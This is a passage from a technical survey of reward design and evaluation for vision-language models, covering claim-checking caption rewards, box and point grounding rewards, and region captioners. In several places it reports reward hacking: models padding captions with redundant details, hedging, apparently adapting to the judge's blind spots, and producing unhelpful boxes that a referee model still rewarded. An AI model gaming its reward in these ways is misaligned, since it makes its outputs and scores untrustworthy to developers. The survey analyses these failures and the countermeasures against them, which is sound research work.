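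CuRe limits padding through the claims themselves. A true claim that matches the reference earns full credit, and a true extra claim earns half. In recall, the number of extra claims that count cannot exceed the number of reference facts still missing. Take the four-claim mug caption again, with its ten true remarks about the table and wall, and ignore the division into categories:

| | Precision | Recall | CuRe reward |
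|---|---|---|---|
| Four claims | 3/4 = 75% | 3/6 = 50% | 0.68 |
| With ten true extra claims | 8/14 = 57% | 4.5/7.5 = 60% | 0.58 |

The extra remarks raised both of DCScore's components but lower CuRe's reward even before the length penalty. Gao and colleagues report that without the cap on recall, the model learned to add correct but redundant details. The reward in *ClaimDiff-RL* has no such cap. Both of its formulas divide by the number of differences, so adding a true detail that the reference lacks makes each existing error count for less.

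A model can also hedge, because a phrase like "a mug that may be red or blue" is hard to call false. *ClaimDiff-RL* instructs its judge to treat such phrases as errors when the image is clear, and a program lowers the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond one per 90 words. Without this penalty, hedging phrases were about twice as common. Another trick is to state that the caption has described everything. The judge in *VCap* (2026) marks down such remarks in a separate score for text quality.

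### Checking the verifier

All these rewards depend on a model that can make the same visual mistakes as the VLM it trains. Three experts audited about 300 of Gemini's labels for *ClaimDiff-RL* and found 87% of them correct. If a verifier had an 87% chance of judging each claim correctly, with independent errors, correcting one false claim in a 20-claim caption would raise the measured precision by 3.7 points on average, but chance errors would typically shift it by about 7.5 points. One caption's score is therefore weak evidence about a single wrong colour, although such noise averages out over many captions.

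A verifier's systematic errors do not average out. If it tends to accept an object's usual colour, the VLM will learn to state that colour. Using several verifiers, as FeedQuill does, helps only if they make different mistakes.

The audit also examined only labels that Gemini had given, so it could not reveal errors that Gemini had missed. In DetailVerifyBench, Gemini missed most of the errors in its own captions. A reference caption gives the judge more to compare, but in *ClaimDiff-RL* Gemini also writes the reference. If Gemini and the VLM both wrongly describe the mug as blue, the judge lists no difference and the mistake goes uncorrected. Such shared errors are likely because the VLM first learned to write captions from Gemini's.

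Gemini also counted the errors in the final evaluation, this time with human captions as references. GPT-5.2 repeated the count, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. The correlation for hallucinations was lower among the models trained with claim rewards (0.45 and 0.46) than for the model before that training (0.65). The researchers suggest that the remaining errors were subtler, but the models may also have adapted to Gemini's blind spots.

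CuRe reduces this risk by using models from two developers. A claim earns full credit only if Qwen3-VL-235B accepts it and it matches a caption by Gemini 3 Pro, so both models must make the same mistake for a false claim to earn full credit. If only Qwen3-VL makes the mistake, the claim can still earn half credit as an extra detail.

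## Rewards based on boxes and points in the image

Some developers train a VLM to mark the evidence for a claim with the coordinates of a box or point, and reward it for choosing the right place. Without coordinates, a claim such as "the mug is red" doesn't indicate which part of the image supports it. A program can often check the coordinates against a reference without a judge, and the reward applies to a step in the reasoning as well as to the final answer.

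### An early test of feedback on regions

*Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback on regions without training the model. The researchers asked a VLM to name the contents of one marked region in a crowded photograph. The VLM then received feedback in the prompt and could revise its answer. The table shows accuracy on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 categories, after three to five rounds.

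| Model | First answer | Asked to review its answer | Told "right" or "wrong" by the same model | Told "right" or "wrong" from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.9% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 53.2% |
| ViP-LLaVA-13B | 35.9% | 25.7% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| CogVLM | 16.0% | 9.1% | 18.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4V | 40.4% | 23.0% | 42.4% | 53.3% |

All four models did worse when simply asked to review their answers. They did slightly better when they checked a proposed label against a crop or a marked copy of the region. Feedback from the answer key helped most, though partly because it kept correct answers from being changed and gave wrong ones several more tries. Even when the prompt stated the correct label, ViP-LLaVA got 25% of the regions wrong.

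### Measuring overlap

The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the model's box and the reference box overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

The same error in pixels costs far more on a small object. Suppose the model's box has the right size but lies 10 pixels too far to the right:

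| Reference box | Area in both boxes | Area in at least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by 100 pixels (the mug) | 9,000 | 11,000 | 0.82 |
| 20 by 20 pixels (its handle) | 200 | 600 | 0.33 |
| 8 by 8 pixels (the chip) | 0 | 128 | 0 |

Many benchmarks count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so only the first would pass. A model can also score points on a large object without locating it, because a box around the whole picture scores 0.4 for any object that fills 40% of it.

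GRPO removes some of this bias because it usually compares responses about the same objects. But if every response in a group misses the chip by 8 pixels or more, they all score 0, so training can't favor the closest one.

### Boxes and points within the reasoning

In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-4B to write coordinates after the name of each important object in its reasoning. One version wrote boxes and another wrote points. For training data, they collected correct answers with reasoning from larger Qwen models. A language model listed the objects that the reasoning relied on, and SAM3, a model that outlines objects named in text, located them. This produced 19,909 examples with 72,381 objects.

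After supervised training on these examples, the model was trained with GRPO. The reward combined answer correctness, a grounding score with half as much weight, and small rewards for format. For boxes, the grounding score is the average IoU over the reference objects, with 0 for any object the response doesn't locate. If the reference objects are the mug and the plate, and the model boxes only the mug, with an IoU of 0.8, it scores 0.4. Extra objects don't lower the score, up to a fixed limit, because the reference list may omit useful evidence.

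A program matches points to objects one to one, and a point can match an object only if it falls inside that object's outline. Each reference phrase, which can cover several objects, gets an F1 score, where precision is the share of points matched to an object and recall is the share of objects matched to a point. If the phrase is "three mugs" and the model puts two points on one mug and one on another, two of the three points and two of the three mugs are matched, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

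| Benchmark | Boxes, no grounding reward | Boxes, with reward | Points, no grounding reward | Points, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 37.2% | 38.8% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| CountQA (counting) | 10.7% | 11.2% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| VSR (spatial) | 66.8% | 68.1% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| EmbSpatial (spatial) | 57.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 60.9% |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | 37.6% | 38.7% | 39.1% | 39.0% |
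| MultihopSpatial (spatial) | 34.9% | 37.7% | 37.0% | 37.0% |

The box reward raised average accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 1.6 percentage points overall. The point reward helped on two and slightly hurt on the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how finely each reward distinguishes between responses. The box reward increases with overlap, whereas the point reward is the same anywhere inside the object's outline and zero just outside it. Supervised training may also have put most points on their objects already, leaving the reward little to correct. Points without a reward did about as well overall as boxes with one, and better at counting, where pointing also limits interference between similar objects.

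Most of the improvement did not depend on the grounding reward. Without it, the box version already averaged 8.0 points more than the original Gemma. Some of those points may come from imitating larger models and training on questions that share a source with three of the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues trained a control on the same reasoning without coordinates, but its responses kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning, and it ended up scoring below the original model on every benchmark. They suggest that coordinates help keep training stable. Because the control collapsed, the comparison doesn't show how much coordinates help a model that trains normally.

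### Why SpatialCORE needed a supervised start

A grounding reward has nothing to score if the model stops writing boxes. *SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, trained on multiple-choice spatial questions. The paper's usual procedure begins with supervised training on 1,000 examples that show the required format. Without this stage, the grounding reward never rose above 0.003 during one epoch of GRPO, and the model eventually stopped producing boxes, though it still reasoned and answered in the correct format. With the supervised stage, 95 to 100% of training responses contained boxes, and the reward stayed between 0.15 and 0.33.

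Sultan and colleagues conclude that the supervised stage mainly establishes the output format. The original model could already draw boxes, but GRPO can reinforce good boxes only if they appear in some of the sampled responses. SpatialCORE penalises a response that omits boxes, but if all four responses in a group omit them, the penalties are similar and largely cancel out. A correct answer without boxes still earns its answer reward.

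The reference boxes come from the detector Grounding DINO. A program pairs each of the model's boxes with a reference box and computes

box score = v × [0.8 × max(0, IoU − τ) + 0.2 × label similarity]

where v is the detector's confidence and τ is a small margin that removes credit for weak overlap. The label similarity depends on shared words. If the model boxes the red mug perfectly but labels it "blue mug", the similarity falls from 1 to 0.5, which costs at most 0.1. The box therefore keeps most of its reward despite the wrong colour.

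SpatialCORE also gives more weight to boxes the model predicts with higher confidence. It measures the uncertainty in the coordinate digits as H, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the box score by 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − H). Another term rewards covering all the reference objects. If the final answer is wrong, the response keeps only 30% of a positive grounding reward.

Before training, the model's uncertainty correlated positively with IoU (+0.38), so the boxes it was more confident about tended to be worse. After training, the correlation was −0.42. Accuracy on the OmniSpatial benchmark was 43.9% for the original model, 45.9% after ordinary GRPO and 48.5% after SpatialCORE. In a separate ablation, removing the confidence weighting lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 52.3%. However, the percentages imply a test of only about 300 questions, so the difference is about 12 answers.

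Errors in the reference boxes matter too. Sultan and colleagues checked 262 boxes by hand and found 96% correct. They deliberately removed, mislabelled or moved 40% of the boxes and trained again. Accuracy fell to 46.7%, still higher than the original model's, but the drop eliminated about 70% of SpatialCORE's lead over ordinary GRPO.

### Citing the right reference box

In a conversation about an image, a question may refer to an object from an earlier turn, as in "the plate to the right of the mug". Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RegionReasoner*, put the mug's coordinates in the prompt and reward the model for citing them in its reasoning. When a question comes with reference boxes, the citation reward is

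reward = k + (cited boxes that match a reference) / (all cited boxes)

where k is 1 if the reasoning mentions a box at all and 0 otherwise. A program halves the reward if the reasoning also cites a box that isn't among the references. With one reference box, citing it correctly earns 2, and citing it along with an invented box earns (1 + ½) / 2 = 0.75. Citing only one of two required boxes also earns 2, because the formula doesn't count omissions.

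Sun and colleagues added two more rewards. One rewards reasoning that reuses key words from the model's descriptions of the scene and the region, and the other rewards the use of words for comparison and position. The table shows average scores over conversations of up to seven turns, which were built from two datasets of object descriptions. The detection scores are for the boxes, and the segmentation scores are for the outlines.

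| Rewards | Detection, RefCOCO+ | Detection, RefCOCOg | Segmentation, RefCOCO+ | Segmentation, RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rewards only | 74.8 | 73.6 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| With citation | 78.9 | 77.1 | 67.9 | 63.6 |
| With citation and consistency | 80.2 | 77.6 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| With all three | 80.7 | 78.2 | 69.6 | 66.5 |

Citation accounts for more than half of the total gain in every column. However, the scores in the first row exactly match those of VisionReasoner, an earlier model designed for single questions. If the first row reports VisionReasoner's results, training on conversations may explain part of the gain that appears to come from citation.

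RegionReasoner's advantage over VisionReasoner grew as conversations went on. On RefCOCO+ detection, it led by 1.0 point in the first turn and 17.7 in the seventh. The reference boxes in these tests came from the model's own earlier answers, so mistakes carried forward.

Because the coordinates are already in the prompt, the model can earn the citation reward by copying them. The reward shows that the model has kept track of the right box, but not that it has examined the region inside. If an earlier turn placed the mug's box on the plate, the model could still earn the reward by citing that wrong box. The scores in the table are better evidence of visual skill, since each turn also requires the model to find a new region.

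### Judging a region by what it shows

A box can contain the right evidence and still have a low IoU. Suppose the question is whether a mug is damaged, and the reference box covers the whole mug, 100 by 100 pixels. If a model boxes only the damage, an 8-by-8-pixel chip, its IoU is 0.006.

Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SER*, raise this objection for video, where several moments and regions may support the same answer. Their Semantic Evidence Reward needs no reference boxes. The VLM in training names an object, a box and a time. A second VLM, the referee, receives the nearest sampled frame with the box drawn on it, a crop of the box, the question, the correct answer and the VLM's response. It grades relevance, meaning whether the crop supports the correct answer, and localization, meaning whether the box fits the named object. Both grades lie between 0 and 1, and the reward for each piece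 of evidence is

reward = time weight × relevance × localization

The time weight falls as the stated time moves away from the nearest sampled frame. Multiplying the grades keeps a high one from making up for a low one. A box around the whole frame might get 1 for relevance but 0.1 for localization, and so earn only 0.1. A tight box around an irrelevant object would also earn little.

On 750 examples, the referee's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, whereas IoU's correlation with the same ratings was only 0.17. IoU is therefore a poor substitute for the human ratings. But the referee's agreement with people on a fixed sample doesn't guarantee that it will remain reliable once a model trains to raise its scores. Xia and colleagues varied the weights of the rewards and tested the models on V-STAR, a video benchmark:

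| Reward | Objects identified | Location (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence reward | 60.0% | 12.4% |
| Answer weight 2, evidence weight 0.5 | 61.6% | 30.7% |
| Answer weight 1, evidence weight 0.5 | 59.1% | 18.5% |
| Answer weight 1, evidence weight 1 | 59.7% | 0.5% |

With the best weights, the referee's feedback more than doubled the IoU without using any box labels. With too much weight on evidence, the boxes hardly overlapped the right objects. Xia and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the referee rewarded boxes that were not useful evidence. The referee may be especially vulnerable because its input includes the VLM's response and the frame with the box drawn on it. In the JUPE tests, both explanations and boxes made judges accept more wrong answers.

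The location scores come from one of V-STAR's two question sequences. In the other, no version scored above about 5%, so the improvement in locating objects was far from general.

### How much of the gain needs the image

A VLM can improve at answering visual questions without learning anything from the training images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by changing what the model received during training. The rewards covered only answers and, in some experiments, format, so the results don't directly test box rewards.

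In one experiment, versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B were trained with GRPO on the same geometry problems and then evaluated on the same test with real images. The original model scored 17.5% on this test.

| Shown with each training question | Gain in points | Share of the real-image gain |
|---|---|---|
| The real image | 23.8 | 100% |
| A caption of the image | 17.1 | 72% |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% |
| A plain grey image | 12.5 | 52% |

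More than half of the gain did not require visual information during training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey images produced 78% of the gain from training on real images, with a 95% interval of 64 to 92%. The models still needed images during testing, as no version gained more than 5 points without them. Learning to give answers in a readable format doesn't explain the result, because the shares of the gain were similar on questions that the original model had already answered in a readable format.

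Longer training on real images could make a model worse at locating things. In two runs of 400 steps, accuracy on the geometry problems rose to 44 and 45%, while accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates fell from 45.5% to about 41%. Those runs also trained the image encoder and used a different selection of problems, so their length may not be the only cause of the drop.

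Ye and colleagues built questions that are almost impossible to answer from the text. Each plot contains labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. The model has to find that point before it can read the answer. A second version of the plot moves the point but keeps the question. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20. They trained one copy of the model on real plots, another on grey images, and a third on real plots with captions that often contained the answer.

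The original model scored 42.5%. Training on real plots raised the score by an average of 32.3 points after 30 steps, and one run reached 87.5% after 100 steps. Training on grey images added essentially nothing. This comparison is less informative than it appears, because the model given grey images almost never answered correctly and so received little reward to learn from.

The version with captions is a better control. It earned nearly the maximum reward in training but gained only 12.0 points when tested without captions. A reward for correct answers therefore teaches a model to find things in an image mainly when it can't get the answer more easily from text. As in *ClaimDiff-RL*, the improvement came without any change to the image encoder.

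Mixing such questions with ordinary ones preserved most of the benefit. When a third of the training questions were of the new kind, the gain on 20-point plots was 27.5 points, compared with 33.0 when all of them were. The mixed training also kept the original model's accuracy on ordinary questions, whereas training only on plots lowered it from 50.9% to 41.9%. All of these plots are synthetic, and the effect on photographs is untested.

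A box reward should be harder to earn without seeing the image than a reward for a short answer, but a model can still earn some reward by guessing that an object is large and near the centre. Training Zhang and colleagues' model on grey images would show how much of its improvement depends on the original images.

### Whether the answer depends on the box

A correct box doesn't show that the model based its answer on that box. The model might box the mug correctly but call it red only because the question suggests that colour. The answer and the box may also both come from the image without either depending on the other. In one of Sultan and colleagues' examples, the original model correctly stated where a lamp was relative to a girl, although its boxes were badly misplaced. Xia and colleagues' results also suggest that locating objects and identifying them are only loosely connected. Location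 scores ranged from 0.5 to 30.7%, while identification scores stayed between 59 and 62%. However, V-STAR scores the two separately, so these results don't show how any single answer arose.

A model may also give a wrong box for an answer that has visual support, because it may identify the right evidence without being able to express its location in coordinates. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested six open VLMs on 719 questions about long documents. When the models had to cite evidence as boxes, 82 to 97% of their correct answers came without adequate evidence. When they instead quoted the supporting text and a separate program located the quotation on the page, the figure fell to 39 to 65%, with little change in answer quality.

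Researchers could test whether an answer depends on a box by moving the box in the model's reasoning from the red mug to the blue plate and letting the model finish its response. If its answer changes from red to blue, the answer depends on the box. They could also test whether the model reads the colour from the region it cites by changing the mug's colour in the image and leaving the box in place.

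## Models that caption a chosen region

In region captioning, a person or a program marks part of an image and the model describes what is there, whereas with a box reward the VLM has to find the evidence itself. The survey *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (2026) treats region captioning separately from grounded dialogue, in which a model links its own text to masks, the outlines of the objects it mentions. Grounded captioning links a caption to masks in the same way. For the mug photograph, a region captioner would receive an outline of the mug and might write "a red mug with a small chip in its rim". A grounded captioner would receive only the photograph, write "a red mug to the left of a blue plate" and attach an outline to each object.

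Early systems could both describe a chosen region and locate the region a phrase refers to. *Kosmos-2* (2023) turned box coordinates into special tokens and linked them to phrases, much as a hyperlink connects a phrase to an address. *GLaMM* (2023) used masks, which follow an object's shape more closely than boxes. Most early region captions were too short to mention small flaws such as a chip.

### How the Describe Anything Model encodes a region

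*Describe Anything* (Lian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Describe Anything Model (DAM), built to write longer descriptions. DAM takes a mask as input, and a segmentation model can convert a click, scribble or box into a mask.

DAM's focal prompt consists of the full image, a crop around the region, and the mask for each. To choose the crop, a program draws a box around the mask and makes it three times as wide and three times as tall. If either side is still under 48 pixels, the program extends it to 48. Away from the image's edges, the crops for the mug photograph would be:

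| Region | Box, in pixels | Tripled | Crop | Share of the crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 100 × 100 | 300 × 300 | 300 × 300 | 11% |
| Handle | 20 × 20 | 60 × 60 | 60 × 60 | 11% |
| Chip | 8 × 8 | 24 × 24 | 48 × 48 | 3% |

The 3-billion-parameter DAM represents the 48-pixel crop with 196 tokens. If these form a 14-by-14 grid, each token covers a square of about 3.4 by 3.4 pixels, and the chip has the area of about five tokens. If the same number of tokens represented a whole photograph of 448 by 448 pixels, the chip would cover about 6% of one token's area. But the crop shows only part of the mug, so the model may need the rest of the photograph to identify the chipped object.

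DAM receives the location as a mask, separate from the image. One layer turns each image patch into a vector, a second layer does the same for the matching patch of the mask, and DAM adds the two vectors. This avoids drawing marks on the image, which can blend into the background or hide part of the object. On Lian and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o scored 61.5% when it received a crop and a masked image, but 17.1% with an image that had marks drawn on it.

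Context enters through gated cross-attention. DAM encodes the full image first, then adds information from it at each layer while encoding the crop:

h′ = h + tanh(γ) × CrossAttn(h, z)

h stands for the crop's vectors and z for the full image's. The cross-attention step adds information from relevant patches of the full image to each patch of the crop. The gate γ is a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the cross-attention step has no effect at first, so training can introduce context without disrupting the pretrained encoder. The language model still receives only 196 visual tokens.

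### DLC-Bench

Lian and colleagues' DLC-Bench uses 892 multiple-choice questions about 100 regions rather than reference captions, which are rarely complete. VLMs drafted the object properties that the questions are based on, and people corrected and added to them. The model being tested describes each region, and Llama 3.1 8B answers the questions from the description, without access to the image.

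Positive questions cover details that belong in the description. For the mug's colour, "red" would earn one point, leaving the colour out would earn none, and "blue" would lose one. A vague but correct answer can earn half a point. Negative questions cover things that don't belong, such as a lid the mug doesn't have or the plate beside it. Leaving them out earns a point, and mentioning them loses one. A description that misidentifies the object can't earn points on either kind of question. The total for each kind is converted to a percentage of its maximum, and the final score is the average of the two percentages.

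The penalty discourages guessing. A model with probability p of naming the right colour gains 2p − 1 points on average by naming one, so it should leave the colour out if p is below one half. However, the negative questions reward brevity. The caption "A mug" would score 0% on the positive questions and 100% on the negative ones, for an average of 50%, which is more than some VLMs get for full descriptions.

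| Model | Average | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM (3 billion parameters) | 67.3% | 52.3% | 82.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 62.5% | 46.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 43.4% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.8% | 36.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 20.3% | 62.2% |

The scores also depend on the judge. *Grasp Any Region* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a new run of DAM that averaged 64.5% with the usual text-only judge. When GPT-4o judged with crops of the image, the average rose to 72.6% and the positive score rose from 47.2% to 61.8%. The judge and its input both changed, so it is unclear which mattered more.

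### What a crop or a full image loses

Lian and colleagues trained versions of DAM with different inputs. In the table, a tight crop contains none of the region's surroundings, while a focal crop is the enlarged crop described above.

| Input | Positive | Negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image only | 32.1% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| Tight crop only | 43.5% | 76.6% | 60.1% |
| Focal crop only | 47.3% | 83.6% | 65.4% |
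| Full image and tight crop, one after the other | 26.3% | 58.6% | 42.4% |
| Full image and tight crop, cross-attention | 45.7% | 80.6% | 63.2% |
| Full image and focal crop, cross-attention | 52.3% | 82.2% | 67.3% |

The full image alone loses the most detail. A tight crop recovers much of it but leaves out the surroundings, which add about 5 points. Once the crop includes them, the full image adds only 1.9 points on average, which is uncertain with 100 regions. Most of the useful context therefore seems to be close to the object.

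Giving the language model both sets of tokens, one after the other, did worse than using either alone. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with three other base models: supplying both sets directly beat DAM-style cross-attention by 8.6, 6.4 and 1.5 points, and cross-attention improved on a crop alone for only two of the models. Their test was not an exact repeat, because they also encoded the full image in more detail, but the poor result for combined tokens may be specific to DAM's base model.

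### From human keywords to self-training

DAM's training data come from two stages. In the first, Lian and colleagues took masks and keywords, such as "mug" or "handle", from human-annotated datasets. They gave a VLM a crop, a masked image and the keyword, and had it expand the keyword into a detailed description. They had found that VLMs are much better at this than at describing a masked region from scratch. DAM then learned to write the descriptions without being given the keyword. This stage produced descriptions of about 603,000 regions, plus 81,000 object parts for one version of the model.

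The second stage uses web images without human labels. One model suggests object names, a detector finds the objects, and a segmentation model outlines them. A version of DAM trained on the first stage then describes each object, with its name as a hint. A program filters the results by the detector's and segmentation model's confidence and by how well SigLIP, a contrastive encoder, rates the match between region and text. This stage added 774,000 regions.

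DAM scored 53.3% when trained on the largest human-annotated dataset alone, 63.8% with the other human-annotated datasets added, and 67.3% with self-training. The architecture also mattered, since VP-SPHINX, an earlier region captioner, scored 50.2% when trained on the same human-annotated regions with which DAM scored 63.8%.

### Successors

DAM describes one region at a time, which makes relations between regions difficult to describe. It can also miss the wider scene, as in one of Lian and colleagues' examples, where it described a frog-shaped slipper as a frog. Wang and colleagues' model, Grasp Any Region (GAR), encodes the full image first and then passes the language model a detailed copy of the features inside each marked region. Those features contain information from the rest of the scene, and the user can mark several regions at once.

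On GAR-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about marked regions, DAM scored 55.1% on colour and 31.7% on relations, while the 8-billion-parameter GAR scored 59.4% and 68.3% respectively. GAR's higher scores came partly from better features and partly from its training data. When trained on DAM's data alone, the smaller GAR scored 13.8% at describing how regions relate. Adding 456,000 descriptions of finely distinguished object categories raised this only to 14.2%, but adding another 414,000 examples about relations raised it to 57.5%.

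*PerceptionDLM* (2026) describes several regions in parallel to save time. It scored 51.9% on DLC-Bench, well below DAM, which suggests that it gives up some accuracy for speed.

*Actor as Its Own Critic* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a region captioner without reference captions. Its method, CycleGRPO, has a model write six captions for a masked region. The same model then tries six times to locate the region from each caption. A caption's reward is the average IoU between the original mask and the six attempts. The model also gets a reward for locating the region, weighted by the caption's reward.

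Using masks from 20,000 images, CycleGRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's DLC-Bench score from 61.9% to 67.7%, which is about the same as DAM's score. On GAR-Bench, the model's accuracy rose by 4.3 points on colour but fell by 3.2 on position and 1.0 on relations. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because attributes help more than relations in finding a mask again. This is plausible, but the changes amount to only three, two and one answers respectively.

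The reward penalises a wrong detail only if it leads the model to outline the wrong region. If the only mug in a photograph is red, a model given the caption "a blue mug" may still outline it, and the caption will receive nearly the full reward. If there is a blue mug nearby, the model could outline that one instead. The same model also writes the captions, so if it misperceives the colour both times, the reward will not reflect the mistake.

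CycleGRPO also improved grounded captioning. On GLaMM's benchmark, it raised recall of the reference objects from 46.6% to 49.6%, so the improved model still missed about half of them. GLaMM itself reached 41.8%.

### Region captions as training data for other models

Region captioners can help align other VLMs by supplying training data, by giving a judge descriptions to compare with a response, and by checking individual claims. The evidence is strongest for training data, but the benefits don't always extend beyond marked regions. After training on region data, GAR scored lower than its base model on V*, the test of small objects (59.2% versus 69.1%), and on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes (58.7% versus 75.0%). Adding 600,000 general examples recovered only about 3 points on each.

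Contrastive encoders can also learn from region captions. In *FG-CLIP*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained CLIP on long captions of whole images, then added 40 million boxes with descriptions. To produce the boxes, they captioned whole images with a VLM, extracted phrases from the captions with a language tool, and located the described objects with a detector. The encoder averages its features inside each box and learns to match the average with the right phrase. They also used Llama-3.1-70B to write hard negatives, which are descriptions that keep the object's name but change its attributes.

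Xie and colleagues tested the encoders on FG-OVD, where a model has to pick the correct description of a boxed region from eleven, so guessing is right 9.1% of the time. In the hardest part, each wrong description changes one attribute. The table also shows accuracy at naming boxed objects in COCO.

| Training | One changed attribute | Object names |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12.0% | 44.2% |
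| Long captions, first stage | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Further training on whole images | 25.4% | 46.8% |
| With region captions | 24.5% | 53.7% |
| With region captions and hard negatives | 46.1% | 52.3% |

On this test, region captions improved recognition of objects but not of attributes. Nearly all of the later gain on attributes came from the hard negatives. The test's wrong descriptions resemble those used as negatives in training, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with how they were edited. The box also makes attribute binding easier. With a box around a mug, for example, the features come mainly from the mug, so the encoder has to recognise red but doesn't have to work out which object is red.

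Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *FG-CLIP 2* from SigLIP 2 instead of CLIP and trained it in English and Chinese. The model the same size as the one in the table reached 52.3%, and a larger one reached 55.5%. Two new losses, which push similar descriptions further apart, contributed only 0.6 points to the 52.3% but added 12.2 points to object naming.

These gains are smaller inside a VLM. Replacing CLIP with FG-CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 raised accuracy by 1.0 point on GQA, which includes questions about attributes, and by 0.9 on POPE. The gain was 3.1 to 7.0 points on RefCOCO, where the model must locate a described object. With FG-CLIP 2, the V* score rose from 47.6% to 50.3%, about five more correct answers. Better region features therefore help a VLM find objects more than they help it answer questions about them.

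### Helping a judge and checking claims

A judge given region descriptions can check a response against them instead of relying only on its own interpretation of the image. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) includes a prompt that supplies region information from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photographs, and instructs the judge to mark false claims about objects, attributes and relations.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model with GRPO, using Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only judge, to compare its captions with reference captions from DAM's training set. The DLC-Bench score rose from 61.9% to 66.2%. CycleGRPO reached 68.0% on the same images without the reference captions, but this lead is too small to show that its reward is better for captioning. Each caption described the same marked region as its reference, so the experiment doesn't show whether region descriptions would help a judge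 assess a whole-image caption.

No published study seems to have tested a region captioner as a verifier of single claims. The closest experiment, in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), used whole video frames. A vision model captioned each frame without seeing the claim, so the claim couldn't influence the caption. A 3-billion-parameter language model then decided whether the caption supported the claim. It rejected all 40 claims with a strict prompt and accepted all 40 with a softer one. The claims rejected under the strict prompt included one that contained "squirrel" where the caption had "squirrel character".

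A stronger language model might compare the texts better, but it would still have to interpret omissions. If DAM describes the mug without mentioning a chip, "the rim has a chip" may be false, or DAM may have left the chip out. Asking a direct question about the region avoids this problem. DAM can answer some such questions, although it was trained only to write descriptions. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) combines DAM's answers from several views of an image by weighted voting. DAM's GAR-Bench scores suggest it would be more useful for checking colours than relations, though its 55.1% on colour is still low for a verifier. The benchmark excludes questions that four strong VLMs all answered correctly, so accuracy on ordinary claims may be higher.

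A verifier must also recognise when the object in a claim is absent. Zhang and colleagues' starting model correctly rejected 58.7% of descriptions with no match in the image, and CycleGRPO raised this to 92.1%. The 1,000 descriptions of absent objects in the training set are a more likely explanation for this gain than the cycle, which Zhang and colleagues credit, because a simpler version of GRPO reached 97.9%.

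### The circularity of filtering with CLIP-style encoders

DAM's self-training keeps a description only if its SigLIP similarity to the region is high enough. DAM's own image encoder is also a SigLIP model, so if it represents a detail poorly, DAM may describe that detail wrongly and the filter may still accept the description as training data. For example, a filter given mainly the frog-shaped slipper would probably also accept "frog".

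Cropping makes the filter less likely to match a colour to the wrong object, since a tight crop of the mug contains little or no blue from the plate. But SigLIP 2 picked the right description in only 24 to 26% of FG-OVD's hardest cases. The filter may do better than this because DAM encodes the cropped region as a separate image, whereas the FG-OVD test takes the region's features from the full image. Lian and colleagues report a 3.5-point gain from self-training as a whole, which doesn't show how many wrong colours the filter removes.

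The same problem can affect a benchmark. To build BoxClass-CN, a Chinese test of region classification, Xie and colleagues kept only pairs of regions and texts that the original FG-CLIP rated above a similarity threshold. They used the test to evaluate FG-CLIP 2, which learned from much of the same data. The filter may have removed regions that both models find difficult. FG-CLIP 2 also beat SigLIP 2 on COCO and LVIS, which people labeled, so its lead doesn't depend on the filter, though the filter may have affected the size of that lead on BoxClass-CN.

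Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem when they built GAR's data. They used a language model to compare each generated description with the category that people had assigned to the image, and kept only the descriptions that agreed. A human label of "slipper" would expose the frog error because it doesn't depend on the encoder. But the category doesn't specify a colour, so this check would miss a wrong one. A filter could catch wrong colours by keeping a description only if it scores higher than copies with one attribute changed. The scores would come from an encoder trained on such comparisons and unrelated to the captioner.

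## Region-level feedback for image generators

Image generators make the same kinds of error as captioners, but the user supplies the text, so the errors appear in the picture. A generator asked for "a red mug to the left of a blue plate" may draw a blue mug and a red plate. Useful feedback has to identify the faulty part of the picture.

Most current generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. Flow models work similarly but follow a fixed path once the starting noise is chosen. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness to that path so developers can train flow models with GRPO.

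### One score for a whole picture

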